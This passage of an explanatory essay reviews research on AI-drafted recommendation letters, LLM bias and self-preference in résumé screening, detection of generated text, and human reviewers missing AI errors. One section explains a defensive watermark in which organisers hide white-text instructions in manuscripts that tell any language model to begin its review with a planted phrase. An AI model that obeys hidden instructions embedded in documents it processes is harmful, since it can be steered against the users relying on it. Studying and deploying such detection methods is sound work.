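In *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, Hirtle and Kovner (2024) analysed 6,362 letters for 2,227 new economists who had applied to a large US research institution. About 12% of the letters recommended the candidate to a top department. Such a recommendation was associated with a 17-percentage-point higher chance of a first job at a top-20 department, when the average chance was 6%.

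Good candidates get both good letters and good jobs, so this correlation does not show that the letters helped them get the jobs. To isolate the letter's effect, Hirtle and Kovner used the fact that some professors praise more generously than others. If candidates with generous letter writers get better jobs than equally able candidates with sterner ones, the letter itself probably helped. This method gave similar results, which Hirtle and Kovner take as evidence that letters directly affect the jobs candidates get.

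One weakness of the method is that they estimated each professor's generosity from letters about the same candidates whose careers they were studying, so a professor who happened to have excellent students would look generous. Candidates with top recommendations also published many more papers in leading journals, whose referees do not normally see the letters, which suggests the letters partly reflect real ability. Hirtle and Kovner offer another explanation, that a good letter brings interviews and contacts that help a young economist publish.

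Even if the whole association is causal, the average loss to women is small. Their letters were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to contain a top recommendation, which makes the loss about 0.3 points (0.015 × 17). Asian candidates' letters were 4.5 to 6 points less likely to contain one, so their loss is 0.8 to 1.0 points, a sizeable share of a 6% chance. Women were still more likely than comparable men to get a top-20 job. Asian candidates were less likely to get one, even after Hirtle and Kovner accounted for their weaker letters.

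### When a model reads the summary

Increasingly, the first reader of an application is a language model. One model may summarise a résumé and another may score the summary. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied this arrangement with 1,073 synthetic résumés covering 232 job titles. They filled in the duties from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and made up to five versions of each résumé with different duties. They then paired each version with three real job postings and put eight names on it in turn, one for a man and one for a woman in each of four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Four models summarised everything twice:

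5,118 résumé versions × 3 postings × 8 names × 4 models × 2 runs = 982,656 summaries

The models were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all small models from 2024. They had to write four sentences per summary, three reporting facts from the résumé and a last one explaining how the person's experience suited the job. They also had to refer to the person as "they" and leave out sensitive attributes, and almost every summary omitted the name. The name could therefore influence a later reader only through the wording.

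The factual sentences changed little when the name on the résumé changed. An automatic checker found most of them well supported by the résumé, whichever name it carried. When one of the researchers reread 50 sentences that the checker had flagged, 40 were acceptable paraphrases and only 3 contained fabrications. Average length and tone also barely changed with the name.

The evaluative sentence varied more, mostly in extreme cases. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1 for agentic language. To allow for random variation, they first measured how much the score changed between runs with the same name. They set a threshold that only about 5% of these repeat runs exceeded, and then calculated

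ratio = share of name swaps above the threshold ÷ share of repeat runs above the threshold

A ratio of 1 means that changing the name had no more effect than running the model again. GPT-4o mini stayed close to 1. In the other three models, several groups appeared among the extreme cases 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as repeat runs would predict. At a ratio of 1.6, for example, 8% of name swaps would produce an extreme change, compared with 5% of repeat runs.

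A sentence can get an extreme agency score without being striking. For one applicant to a chief executive's job, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The phrases scored 0.08 and 0.90 for agency, though many people would find them about equally strong. Nghiem and colleagues credit their agency classifier to the Kelly and Joseph study, and it got only about two-thirds of sentences right when Wan and Chang tested it.

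To find out whether such differences affect decisions, the researchers had Gemma and GPT-4o mini score applicants from 1 to 10 for their fit with the job. The judges read the original résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary. If a score of 6 is enough to go forward, the decision flips when one name reaches 6 and another does not. With eight names there are 28 possible pairs, so if k names reach the threshold,

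flip rate = k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

If three names pass and five fail, 15 of the 28 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 54%. The averages for summaries written by Gemma were much lower:

| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o mini as judge | Flip rate, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence alone | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Decisions were least stable when the judge saw only the evaluative sentence. Adding the factual sentences to give the full summary made decisions about as stable as they were with the résumé itself. The full summary still produced less stable decisions than the résumé in the tenth of cases where the evaluative sentence had varied most. In those cases, 15.2% of applicants got scores at least two points apart under different names when the judge read the full summary, compared with 7.2% when the judge read their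 résumés.

### Why an audit of averages can miss this

Suppose one applicant scores 7 under a White name and 5 under a Black name, and another scores the reverse. Both names average 6, so an audit that compares group averages would find no difference. Yet with a pass mark of 6, each applicant would be accepted under one name and rejected under the other.

In the simulation, when the judges read résumés, average scores differed slightly between groups, with Black and Hispanic women tending to score highest and White men lowest. When GPT-4o mini read only the evaluative sentence, the differences between groups disappeared, but each applicant's score varied more when the name changed. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability". To detect it, an auditor has to compare the same applicant's results under different names before averaging.

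But the name is probably not the main cause. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an extreme difference, rerunning the model with the same name also produced one. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%. Changing the name mostly affected summaries that were already unstable, so some of the flips in the table would have happened anyway. An employer could find about three-quarters of the risky cases by running the same summary twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

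Nghiem and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's work on arbitrary algorithms to argue that arbitrary exclusion can be harmful even when no group does worse on average. A rejected applicant could reasonably complain about this, but the complaint is different from discrimination. The results also come from synthetic résumés and small, older models, with no human recruiter involved. Current models may be more consistent, and a person reading the same summaries may pay less attention to small changes in wording.

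### Models that prefer generated text

A model that reads applications may also favour text that a model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before chatbots were common. Language models then wrote a new opening summary for each one from the rest of the résumé. Each model compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger. The facts about the applicant stayed the same, and only the description changed.

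The researchers measured bias as

bias = share of choices for the model's own text − share for the other text

After adjustment for measurable features of the writing, such as length and complexity, the bias was 67 to 82 percentage points for the five larger models. GPT-4o had the highest bias, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. Small models showed much less bias or none. The preference remained when the models had only polished a summary the applicant had written, which is closer to how many people use chatbots.

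The generated summaries may have been better in ways the adjustment missed. To check this, Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summaries when people preferred the human-written ones. This is useful evidence, though only three people judged each type of comparison.

Most of the advantage seems to come from using a model at all, and much less from using the same one as the employer, so "self-preference" may be the wrong name for the effect. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it preferred DeepSeek's by 39 points. DeepSeek did favour its own summaries over those of the other two models, but only by 12 to 16 points after adjusting for quality. When the researchers used human judgments of quality instead, none of the three models significantly favoured its own text over another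 model's.

Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist. Each pool contained two résumés for each of five people, one human-written and one with a summary by the judging model, and the model picked four of the ten. Without bias, each kind would fill two places on average. Across 24 occupations, applicants with generated summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list. If that compares the two groups' selection rates, résumés with generated summaries filled about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places on average.

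Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 61 points and Llama's from 79 to 30. Combining GPT-4o with two small models in a majority vote reduced its bias to 30. But replacing the small models with coin tosses would have reduced it to about 41, because GPT-4o's vote would then matter only when the coins disagreed. The majority vote may reduce bias largely by making the choice more random, which also makes it less sensitive to real quality.

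If these results carry over to reference letters, a professor who writes one without AI could put the student at a disadvantage when a model reads it. This is a guess, because the experiment used short summaries of résumés. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, a "lock-in" effect, in which applicants copy the style that models reward until it dominates.

### Shared errors and later training data

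When many signatories use the same model, their letters may all contain the same mistake about a person. Suppose each of an applicant's three letters has a 10% chance of seriously underrating her. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three letters underrate her is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If all three come from one model that always makes the same error about her, the chance is one in ten. The average letter is no worse in the second case, but her other letters can't correct the error.

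The kind of error determines how close real letters come to either extreme. The unstable wording in *Bias in the Tails* often changed when the model ran again, so three signatories would probably get different results. A consistent skew, such as the gender gap that Wan and Chang found in every comparison, would be much more likely to recur. The same reasoning applies to employers who screen with one model. This is an argument from probability, and testing it directly would require following the same applicants through many letters and employers.

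Generated descriptions may also enter the data used to train later models. If a model calls women in some profession "supportive" more often than human writers do, and people publish those biographies, a later model may learn the association from more examples. Nghiem and colleagues cite research in which biases grew as models worked repeatedly on model output. That this also happens with descriptions of real people is conjecture. The risk is probably greatest for public biographies, because reference letters, performance reviews and care records are usually confidential. Developers can also filter their training data.

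### What a warm letter is worth

A letter helps a committee only if stronger applicants get stronger letters. Bayes' rule shows how much the committee can learn from high praise:

odds after reading = odds before × P(praise | strong applicant) ÷ P(praise | weaker applicant)

Suppose one applicant in five is outstanding, and professors give their highest praise to 40% of outstanding students and 5% of the others. Such praise multiplies the odds that an applicant is outstanding by 8, from 1:4 to 2:1, which raises the probability from 20% to 67%. If chatbots write the same praise for 95% of both groups, the probability stays at 20%, and the committee learns nothing from the praise even if it is true.

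These figures are invented, but the danger is plausible. Nearly all of the GPT-3.5 letters that Kaplan and colleagues generated scored at the top of the scale for positive tone. But counting words can miss differences that a committee would notice, and letters by people are often very positive too. A fair test would compare how well readers can tell strong applicants from weaker ones using AI-written letters and using letters by people.

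If praise loses its value, committees will probably rely more on grades, test scores and the reputation of the applicant's university. That would hurt an applicant like Anna Reyes if her best work was rebuilding a failed experiment and her transcript doesn't show it. A professor can still make the letter informative by describing that work or by comparing her with earlier students. In the letters Hirtle and Kovner studied, a recommendation to top departments is similarly informative because most candidates did not get one.

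## Can readers tell that a document was generated?

In most tests, readers recognise generated text only slightly better than they would by guessing. Some people who write with language models every day do much better. The best detection software does too, although it can mistake a person's polished draft for a generated one.

### Letters, messages and school plans

The test that most resembles the work of an admissions or promotion committee is *Brain versus bot* (2023), by Carl Preiksaitis and colleagues. They invented four candidates for promotion in academic medicine, with no indication of gender. Two experienced members of the team wrote recommendation letters for the candidates in the usual way, and two junior members who had never written such letters used ChatGPT. Then 32 physicians, most of them full professors, each read eight of the 16 letters and guessed whether each was written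 by a person or with ChatGPT. According to Dolan's *ChatGPT-created letters of recommendation are nearly indistinguishable from human-authored letters, study finds* (2023), the physicians were right 59.4% of the time. That is about 152 of 256 guesses, compared with the 128 expected by chance.

The physicians gave higher ratings to letters they believed a person had written, but a letter's actual origin made no difference to its rating. They may have marked down letters they suspected a chatbot had written, or assumed that weak letters came from a chatbot.

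Clinicians did about as well with replies to patients' messages. Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, showed 49 clinicians ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The clinicians correctly identified 73% of the generated replies, but they also labelled half of the doctors' replies as generated. Their overall accuracy was therefore 61.5%, and of the replies they called generated, about 59% were (73 ÷ (73 + 50)). Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, describe an earlier test in which laypeople did slightly better; 392 Americans classified about 65% of GPT-3.5 and human replies correctly.

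In a University of Virginia study, 56 special educators wrote goals for individualized education programs, the plans that US schools must write for pupils with disabilities. They wrote goals from a pupil's profile, then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same facts. Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) reports no significant difference in ratings on six dimensions, including clarity and measurability. Blad (2025), in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*, describes the raters as experienced special educators. The ratings measured quality, however, and two equally good texts can still look obviously different.

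Real committees usually don't know to look for generated text. Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, had medical faculty rate letters for residency candidates without telling them that some were generated. The abstract does not name the model.

| Candidates | Average rating, human letters | Average rating, generated letters |
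|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| Lower quality | 2.85 | 4.17 |

The faculty preferred the generated letters, but only the human-written letters helped them tell strong candidates from weak ones, by 0.78 points. This is direct evidence that generated praise can be less useful to a committee, at least when the committee does not know which letters to discount.

### Newer tests, and the people who do well

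Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 and found that accuracy mostly clustered around chance. In the studies of application statements, manuscripts and essays, it averaged 58%. Some of them tested the very people who judge such documents:

| Text | Readers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Personal statements for medical school | 17 admissions committee members | 56% |
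| Full manuscripts on oral and facial surgery | 20 surgeons | 54% |
| School essays | 60 trainee teachers | 49.9% |
| Personal statements for a physical therapy course | 2 admissions raters | 97% and 99% |

The last result is a striking exception, but it is based on two people. Ramos's table does not list the models, so it cannot show whether recognition gets harder as models improve.

These tests may also overstate what people notice in ordinary reading, because they ask readers to look for generated text. In one small study in the review, women who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. Judging more texts may not improve accuracy. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human from generated writing. After about 30 texts,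 their accuracy fell and they answered "fake" more often.

Short training has little effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which training raised accuracy on text by GPT-3, an older model, to only about 55%. Long experience seems to matter more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge 300 articles, half of them generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four people who rarely or never wrote with language models caught 56.7% of the generated articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. A fifth person, who edited generated text every day, was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four more with similar experience. The majority vote of these five was right on 299 of the 300 articles.

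Some of the five experts did poorly individually, which the combined vote doesn't show. One caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, and none of the 30 o1-pro articles that the researchers had reworded to sound more human. In the round with the reworded articles, another expert wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 human-written articles as AI-generated. A committee therefore has reason to be careful about relying on a single expert, even a confident one.

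The experts relied on words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The other readers tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. The experts' clues may work less well on reference letters, because professors also use stock praise and optimistic endings. The newest model named in these tests of human readers is o1-pro, from 2024, so it is unclear whether frequent users would do as well with models from late 2026.

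### Detection software and the 21% figure

Many free detectors run a text back through a language model and calculate how predictable it was. The simplest score is the average log probability of its tokens:

score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and wᵢ is the token at position i. Generated text tends to score higher than human text because a model mostly picks likely tokens. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero instead use a classifier trained on many human texts and generated counterparts.

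The most public trial of these tools has been in peer review. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that Pangram's detector, EditLens, classed 15,899 reviews submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference as fully generated and found some AI involvement in over half of all the reviews. Pangram Labs, which published the analysis, sells the detector. EditLens sorts each text into one of five categories, from fully human through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully generated. The company states an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on fully human text. As a check, it ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none was classed as fully generated.

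That check shows that Pangram rarely accuses someone who used no AI. But ICLR allowed referees to correct their spelling and grammar with a language model, and reviews from 2022 cannot reveal how often Pangram mistakes such polishing for full generation. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested this independently. They took human reviews from 2013 to 2017 and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open-weight models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers. Each detector could label a review "AI", "mixed" or "human":

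| How the review came about | Pangram labels it "AI" | GPTZero labels it "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Careful polishing alone cannot explain the ICLR figure. Even if every referee who wrote their own review had polished it, an error rate of 3.1% would account for at most about three of the 21 percentage points. But this test used unusually careful polishing, with explicit instructions to preserve the content. When looser prompts let the models add material, Pangram labelled about a fifth of the polished reviews "AI". It also gave that label to nearly all the reviews that a model had expanded from a person's points. The 21% is therefore better read as the share of reviews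 in which a model wrote much of the text, though some of the referees who submitted them may have read the paper and formed their own opinion.

Emi argues that many referees used AI for more than phrasing their own opinions, because referees gave higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement. If AI had only helped with phrasing, Emi reasons, the scores should be the same. This is suggestive, but lenient or hurried referees may also be more likely to use a chatbot.

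An earlier study, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), estimated that models had substantially modified or written 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its method estimates the share across a whole collection and does not identify which reviews contain such text. Because this estimate is a share of text and Pangram's is a share of reviews, comparing them does not show how fast the use of models in reviewing grew.

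People can also disguise generated text with "humanizer" programs, which reword it to escape detection. After Saha and colleagues ran fully generated reviews through one, Pangram labelled 44.6% of them "AI", down from 100%, and another 48.2% "mixed". The program could also make honest referees' reviews more likely to be flagged. GPTZero labelled 65.6% of the human-written, polished reviews "AI" after rewording, up from 3%.

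### A phrase hidden in the manuscript

Conference organisers have another option, because they control the file that a referee would upload to a chatbot. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed a way to use this:

1. The organisers pick a phrase at random from a long list. It might be an invented citation, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008), this paper".
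2. They hide an instruction in the manuscript, for example in white text on a white page, telling any language model to start its review with that phrase.
3. A referee uploads the file, asks a chatbot for a review and pastes in the result.
4. The organisers search the review for the phrase.

This is a form of watermarking, or planting a hidden mark in a text to reveal its origin. With white text and invented citations, the phrase appeared in an average of 98.6% of generated reviews across models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It remained more than 94% of the time after another model paraphrased the review.

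A referee who writes the review without a model has no way of knowing the phrase. With 9,999 surnames and 11 possible years, the list holds 109,989 citations, so even a referee who happens to start with one of them has only a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching the one for that paper. For a whole conference, the risk of accusing anyone falsely is

P(at least one false accusation) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) ÷ N

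where N is the number of phrases on the list, m is the number of reviews, and each x counts the listed phrases that one review contains in the relevant position. If 100 human reviews happened to start with a listed citation, the risk would be at most 100 ÷ 109,989, or about 0.1%. If the sum is too large, the organisers exclude some reviews or phrases before they look up which phrase belongs to which paper. Unlike a detector's error rate, this limit does not depend on how people write, so a referee with a machine-like style is no more at risk than anyone else. In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, the same team reports no false positives among 38,050 human-written reviews from ICLR 2021 and 2024.

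The machine-learning conference ICML used the method in 2026, choosing two phrases per paper from a list of 170,000. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that it flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 referees who had agreed not to use language models. These referees then faced penalties. The researchers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001, and a person checked every flag in case the referee was only pointing out the hidden text.

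The 1% is a minimum. Referees could avoid detection by finding the instruction, rewriting the output or giving the chatbot their own notes instead of the file, and some models ignored the instruction. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The figure is consistent with Pangram's 21%, since ICML acted only against referees who had promised to use no AI, and its method mainly catches careless pasting.

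Hidden instructions can also harm authors. At NeurIPS 2026, another AI conference that used them, the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden text when he converted a manuscript to a Word document. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to trick a chatbot, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

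Hiding an instruction in the source file would rarely help readers detect generated reference letters or performance reviews. Professors draft from memory and managers from notes, so the reader has no file to put the instruction in.

### What a flag is worth

Committees that want to screen letters would have to rely on detectors. How far they should trust a flag depends on how many of the letters are generated, as well as on the detector's accuracy:

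P(generated | flagged) = (d × g) ÷ (d × g + f × (1 − g))

Here g is the share of letters that are generated, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human letters that it wrongly flags. Suppose a university screens 10,000 letters with a detector that catches 95% of generated letters and wrongly flags 1% of human ones:

| | If 20% are generated | If 2% are generated |
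|---|---|---|
| Generated letters | 2,000 | 200 |
| Generated letters flagged | 1,900 | 190 |
| Human letters flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged letters that are generated | 96% | 66% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, a third of the letters it flags were written by people. Human readers do much worse. A reader who judged letters as accurately as the clinicians judged patient messages would flag 146 generated letters and 4,900 human-written ones in the second case, so only about 3% of the flagged letters would be generated.

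At Pangram's stated error rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would wrongly flag about one human letter. But that rate applies to letters written without AI. If half of the human writers had polished their letters with a model, and the detector misjudged 3.1% of those letters, it would wrongly flag about 152, and only about 55% of all flagged letters would be fully generated. The 3.1% rate comes from peer reviews, and the rate for reference letters could be higher or lower.

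Even a correct flag does not show that a letter is wrong. The ICML organisers likewise said they were not judging the quality of the reviews they caught. If a detector flagged Anna Reyes's letter, the claim that her lab reports were among the best in the class might still be true, and her professor might have checked it. A professor who writes every word can still misremember her work or add a doubt-raiser. Trix and Psenka found more doubt-raisers in human-written letters for women than in those for men, while Mao and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrote almost identical letters for Hannah and Eric. A committee that rejected generated letters and trusted the rest could therefore rely on the more skewed ones.

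## Do human reviewers correct errors and skew in a draft?

Readers usually can't tell which documents a model wrote, so most of the protection against errors and skew has to come from the person who checks the draft. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup rely on that check when they hold managers responsible for what they submit.

A reviewer needs different information to catch an error than to catch skew. A professor can check the claim "Her lab reports were consistently among the best in the class" by looking up Anna Reyes's marks. To find out whether her letter is less agentic than a man's would have been, the professor would need to compare it with a letter about a man with the same record, but no such letter was written.

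### Errors that physicians sent to patients

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

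Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty AI-drafted replies to patient messages. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, which does not name the model that wrote the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. That means they left more than 50 of the 80 faulty replies uncorrected.

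Some physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the draft without any edits. So at least 20%, or four physicians, edited the draft without correcting the error. An employer that treated edits as proof of careful review would misjudge these physicians.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. A recruiting experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, cited by Kaya and Bogers (2026) in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, offers some support for this. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

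This raises the worry that better models will make reviewers careless enough to cancel out the improvement. The share of messages that go out with an error is

share sent with an error = e × m

where e is the share of drafts that contain an error and m is the share of those errors that reviewers miss. In the simulation, e was 4 ÷ 18, or 22%, and m was about 67%, so about 15% of replies went out with an error. If a better model halved e to 11%, then at most 11% would go out with an error, even if the physicians stopped checking altogether. Reviewers who already miss two-thirds of errors have little vigilance left to lose.

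The real rate of dangerous drafts is probably lower than 22%. Hu and colleagues summarise a study in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If physicians missed two-thirds of those, nearly 5% of replies would still be dangerous.

All 20 physicians in the simulation worked from drafts, so the results cannot show how many would have missed the blood clot without one. The patients were also fictitious, and a physician who knew the child's history might have suspected diabetes sooner.

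### Who removed the errors in dictated notes?

A much more encouraging figure comes from *For the record*, which reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figure is originally from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They compared each version of 217 notes, which physicians at two US health organisations had dictated in 2016, with a careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

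The percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error, and the notes went through two rounds of human review:

| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Total significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After editing by a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician reviewed and signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

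Professional transcriptionists accounted for nearly all of the improvement. They reduced the number of significant errors by 427, and the physicians reduced it by another 20. The physicians removed about half of the significant errors that reached them, compared with about a third in Biro's simulation. The two studies seem to conflict only because the 7.8% includes the transcriptionists' corrections. A professor or manager who drafts with a chatbot rarely has a professional to correct the text.

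The physicians in the older study also had an easier task, because they had dictated the notes themselves. Speech-recognition errors are often absurd. The software wrote "cereal" for "serial" and turned a Toyota Camry into "an Academy". A language model's errors usually make sense in context, so they are harder to spot.

Not all the speech-recognition errors were so obvious. In one note, the software inserted "no" before the mention of a bile duct obstruction that the physician had observed. In another, the physician prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, and the signed note read like a normal prescription.

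### Following biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether people correct an AI's skew. Participants recruited online shortlisted job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. All four qualified candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled their race.

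Each participant completed four scenarios. The first had no recommendations. The other three, in random order, had balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias was based on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Because participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, one group always got two places and the other got one. Wilson and colleagues recorded which group got two. After exclusions, they had 1,526 shortlists from 528 people. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, the results were:

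| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants favoured them |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups about equally when they had no advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and when it was severely biased, they resisted it slightly. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

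The 90% figure means that White candidates got two of the three places on 90% of the shortlists. The other group always got one, so the figure is less extreme than it may sound. The researchers had also matched the qualified candidates' work histories for quality, which made the AI's recommendation a convenient tie-breaker. This is a weak test of automation bias because reviewers had no evidence against the AI's choice. Each shortlist was defensible, and the discrimination appeared only when the researchers combined them.

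Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and this seemed to help. The test is a timed sorting task, used here to measure how strongly people associate race with social status. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped by 13% when participants began with it.

The paper supports a weaker claim. Among people who took the test first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs was about 13% higher, and preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs was about 13% lower. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect of taking the test first varied with the job's status, but the paper reports no such variation with the AI's advice. The test may have made people think about stereotypes without making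 them less willing to follow the AI.

A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect participants either. Those who said its recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, but by 49% when equally severe bias went against it. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people mainly resist the bias they expect. A manager who has learned to look for reviews that describe women as warm and helpful might miss a draft that undersells a man. Such drafts are a realistic possibility, since several newer models favour women when they score résumés.

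### A warning that made little difference

Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations once they noticed the bias in them. But telling people about the bias may not be enough. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

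The researchers first had members of the public add up numbers under time pressure and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done. One group of professionals decided alone. A second group got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

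The second and third groups were equally likely to follow their models, and neither followed closely. Even when the model graded one person clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not find automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either model.

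But even this weak influence passed on the skew. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. The fair model's advice removed that preference, while the generic model's advice turned it into a preference for men and also disadvantaged Italians. A reviewer who mostly ignores a model's advice can still pass on its bias if the advice is always skewed in the same direction.

The professionals also tended to favour people of their own nationality, and the fair model did not remove that bias. In its summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

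The people in Wilson's experiment followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did, probably in part because they had little else to go on, as the candidates were equally qualified and time was short. The European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores, and had just written down which of these they valued. If this explanation is right, people depend on a model most when they lack other grounds for a decision. A professor who barely remembers a student would then be likely to accept more of a draft than one who supervised her for a year.

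### Recruiters who improved on the AI's list

The most favourable evidence for human review comes from real recruiting. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 job searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a matching model recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could review this list before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs, or skip the list and search on their own.

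The researchers measured gender balance with a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of women selected ÷ share of men selected

If recruiters contact 100 of every 1,000 men in the database and 81 of every 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.81. A ratio of 1 means that women and men are equally likely to be selected, and a lower one means that women are under-represented. The average ratios were:

| Candidates | Parity ratio |
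|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, without human review | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the AI's list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list itself | 0.791 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters who used the AI's list achieved better gender balance than either the AI alone or recruiters who did not use it.

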